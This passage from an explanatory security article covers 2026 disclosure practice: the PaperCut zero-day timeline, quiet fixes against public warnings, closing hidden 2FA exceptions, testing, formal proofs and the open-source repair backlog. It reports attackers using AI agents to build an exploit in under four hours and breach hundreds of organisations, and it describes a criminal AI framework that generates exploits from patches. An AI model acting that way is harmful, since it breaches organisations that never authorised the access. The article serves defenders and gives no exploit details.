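Beazley Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in PaperCut NG/MF* (2026) dates the first known attacks to 26 August. Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026) covers PaperCut's warning and first patches. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA*, a French news report, gives the date when a separate attacker, who used AI agents, hit their first victim.

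| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | First known attacks |
| 27 August | PaperCut warns customers and urges them to restrict web access |
| 27–28 August | PaperCut releases an emergency patch, then a second one |
| 31 August | The attacker using AI agents reaches a first victim |
| By 10 September | PaperCut has fully tested releases available |

The attacker with AI agents therefore struck four days after the warning and three days after the second patch. Building the attack, from an empty workspace to a real victim, took under four hours, according to research by the security firm GreyNoise cited in Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026). The campaign compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations, including 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

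Administrators who updated promptly had to update again because researchers found ways around the first patch. PaperCut (2026) issued three emergency patches before the tested releases. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reported that 47% of about 2,500 installations tracked by the security firm Huntress ran versions too old to have a patch at the time. Their owners could still restrict access to the server, but only because PaperCut had named the product.

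The case shows that a few days can be too long to wait before acting on a warning. It doesn't show how long attackers generally need after a disclosure, because some were already exploiting the flaws before PaperCut's warning. Public exploit code was also available by 31 August, and it is unclear whether the attacker with AI agents used it.

PaperCut also contacted customers directly. It used licensing records, usage data and public scans to find the most exposed ones, and sent alerts through a mailing list and inside the product, a feature it had added after an incident in 2023. An open-source project may have no list of its users, because anyone can download and share the software. But it could still build alerts into the product to reach administrators who never read the news.

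### Quiet fixes in open-source software

In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Google Threat Intelligence Group had found a criminal AI framework that compares the code of popular web applications before and after patches and produces exploits without human input. This weakens the case for quiet fixes in open-source software, because the patched code is public even when the developer doesn't announce the fix.

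A quiet fix can still delay attacks. An attacker without such a tool has to notice one important change among many, and administrators whose systems install every update automatically are protected without any publicity. Publicity also attracts copycats and creates extra work. After two patches for the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and the security community had to check each one.

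An administrator may reasonably put off a routine update, since updates sometimes break things. A security warning is a reason to install it that day, restrict access in the meantime and look for signs of an intruder. But a warning without details can still be hard to act on. *PaperCut Sicherheitslücke*, a German article written while PaperCut was still disclosing little about its flaws, called the lack of detail understandable but unsatisfying for IT teams that had to set priorities.

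A calculation with invented numbers shows how automation affects exposure to attack. Let u be the share of installations still unpatched when attacks could begin, and a the chance that attacks do begin. The average share exposed to attack is then u × a.

| Policy | u | a | u × a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet fix | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Public warning | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Quiet fix, with attackers comparing code automatically | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

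In this example, the quiet fix is safer until automated comparison makes an attack more likely. Automation could also make an attack more likely after a public warning, but the chance would have to reach 0.5 before the warning was as risky as the quiet fix. Nobody has published the real values for the administration tool, and they would differ between projects.

The best general policy is probably to name the product and the fixed version as soon as the patch is ready, and to withhold the technical details for a few weeks. Naming the product shows attackers where to look, but those who compare code automatically would have found the change anyway. Google had good reason to withhold the name briefly while administrators installed the patch. Seven months later, that reason is much weaker, because attackers have had plenty of time to study the change and an administrator running an old version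 may still not know about the fix.

### Designing out hidden exceptions

A maintainer can make this type of error less likely by enforcing the second factor in one place. Every route into the product, including the scripting interface and the password-reset page, must then use the same code to check whether the user still has to provide a factor. This single choke point is the standard remedy for alternate-path flaws, and it helps meet OWASP's requirement that all login pathways be equally strong. The shared code could still contain a bad exception, which would affect every route at once, but a reviewer would have far less code to read to find it.

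That code should also refuse access by default, as OWASP has long advised for access control generally. It should grant a full session only when it has a record that the user passed every required factor. Suppose a developer adds a login route and forgets about 2FA. If the code lists the routes that need a second factor, the new route will let people in without one. It is much safer to list the exempt routes, because the new route will then demand a second factor and someone will soon complain that it doesn't work.

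Some exceptions are necessary. For example, an old backup script may be unable to enter a code until someone rewrites it. The maintainer can put such an exception in a visible list, with a reason, a responsible person and an end date, and have the software record each use. Unlike a hardcoded trust assumption, the exception then expires unless someone renews it, and the script stops working. In the earlier office building example, the guard's standing order about the shuttle would have expired too.

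Settings need similar care because two that are reasonable on their own can conflict. In the Anthropic study of 25 open-source projects that TechRadar described, Claude counted 3,842 security-related options, or about 154 per project. An average project therefore has nearly 12,000 possible pairs, too many for a person to review. The study found 162 combinations that the software accepted although its documentation did not explain how they should behave. A program can refuse to start when it detects contradictory settings.

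Anthropic also recommended reducing the amount of code that people can reach before logging in. OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, let them reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. Its developers fixed this in version 10.6, which made about 20% of the code unreachable before login. Similarly, removing an obsolete login route also removes any exception hidden in it.

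### Tests that expect the login to fail

A test that enters the right password without the 2FA code and expects the login to fail may not catch this type of flaw. The administration tool did enforce 2FA, so it could have passed such a test while the exception remained undetected.

The tests therefore have to vary the circumstances on which an exception might depend. A product with six login routes, three types of account and four kinds of device or connection has 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations. A computer can try them all whenever a developer changes the code. Each attempt should fail unless the list of approved exceptions covers it. If the test program takes its routes from the product, it will also cover new ones without a developer having to remember them. It will still miss an exception that depends on a circumstance the tests don't vary.

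After repairing a flaw, developers normally keep a test that would detect it if it came back. In an open-source project that test is public, and attackers can sometimes understand the flaw more easily from the test than from the patch. A project can publish the patch first and add the test after users have had time to update.

Writing the rule down also helps reviewers. In Anthropic's December experiment, a model reviewing code found nearly twice as many logic bugs when it had the rules. A maintainer could write that no route may grant a full session to a user with 2FA turned on until that user has passed the second factor. Attackers can read the rule too, but they could easily have guessed it.

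### What a machine-checked proof adds

Unlike tests, which cover only the cases that someone runs, a formal proof can cover every case within its stated limits, and another program can check each step of it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented joint work with Theorem, a company that specialises in this method. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that had taken experts years.

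According to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into mathematical statements. It then proved that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under specified conditions, and a separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also repaired bugs it found and proved the new versions. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which helps explain why ordinary testing had missed it. Another was a logic error that let a user bypass a restriction on loading files.

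A proof that a program never crashes would not have revealed the 2FA bypass, because the faulty login ran normally. The maintainer would have needed to prove a rule about logins, such as this one:

For every session s that the program can create: full(s) and enabled(s) → second(s)

Here full(s) means the session gives full access, enabled(s) means its user has turned on 2FA, and second(s) means the user passed the second factor during this login. The arrow means "implies". A hardcoded exception that gave a user with 2FA turned on full access without passing the second factor would make the rule false, so the proof would fail, even if the exception applied only in circumstances no tester had thought of.

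But the proof covers only the stated rule. If the developer believed the exception was safe, they might have written it into the rule, and the computer would then have accepted a proof of a flawed login. New York Times reporter Metz likewise notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

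The October proofs also covered only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, in a simulated Linux environment. An administration tool serves several people at once and depends on a database, a browser and other software. Proving the login rule for such a tool would require assumptions or proofs about all of these. A more practical first step is to put the login decision in a small separate component and prove the rule for that. The maintainer would still need to ensure that no route bypasses the component.

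### The repair backlog

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with its models, keeps a public ledger of flaws found in open-source projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported an analysis of the ledger as of 2 November 2026. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, the ledger listed 5,276 flaws, of which 217, or about 4%, were marked as fixed. Maintainers had received another 4,866, and the remaining 193 had not yet been sent to them.

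The true number of repairs is probably higher. The security company VulnCheck, which did the analysis, notes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches. VulnCheck had itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly patched in their own products.

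Still, VulnCheck found that the number of flaws marked as fixed rose by only 15 between September and November, while the total number of findings rose by nearly 12,000. Duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in the same period. VulnCheck thinks the longer a finding goes unaddressed, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. A criminal could also find it first and would not report it.

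Some of the reports don't need a repair, but each still takes time to read. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything, and curl's developers rejected 19 of the 34 they had assessed or were assessing. Anthropic has also had trouble keeping up. In October, its reviewers had checked about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

The shortage extends beyond open-source projects. Help Net Security reported on a July survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders, in which 37% said the biggest barrier to a safer software supply chain was detecting more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to invest next in more detection. Paying maintainers, or sending a tested patch with each report, would probably help more than sending them another long list of flaws. The administration tool's maker had an unusually clear reason to act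 quickly, because Google could tell it that criminals already had an exploit.

### What administrators could do without the name

An administrator who read Google's report in May could have updated every web administration tool in use, since the patch was already available. Old versions may never have received the fix, so the best available precaution today is to install the current supported release of each tool. Without the name of the affected tool, though, nobody can confirm that a release contains the fix.

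Administrators can take two further precautions, each reducing one term in the earlier formula for the flaw's value to an attacker, N × p × t. They can reduce N, the number of installations an attacker can reach, by allowing connections to the login page only from trusted addresses or through a private network. PaperCut gave its customers similar advice before it had a patch. If the private network has its own 2FA, bypassing the administration tool's 2FA is not enough to get in. Administrators can reduce p, the share of installations for which an attacker has a working password, by replacing reused or leaked passwords and deleting unused accounts. Turning off 2FA would also reduce t, but it would leave the account open to anyone with the password.

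A patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Attackers on PaperCut servers installed ordinary remote-access software so they could return later. An administrator should therefore look for unfamiliar accounts and programs, and for logins by 2FA users with no record of the second step. If there are signs of a break-in, PaperCut's advice to its customers, as Beazley Security reported it, also makes sense here: secure the existing backups, wipe and rebuild the server, and restore a clean backup from before the suspicious activity began.
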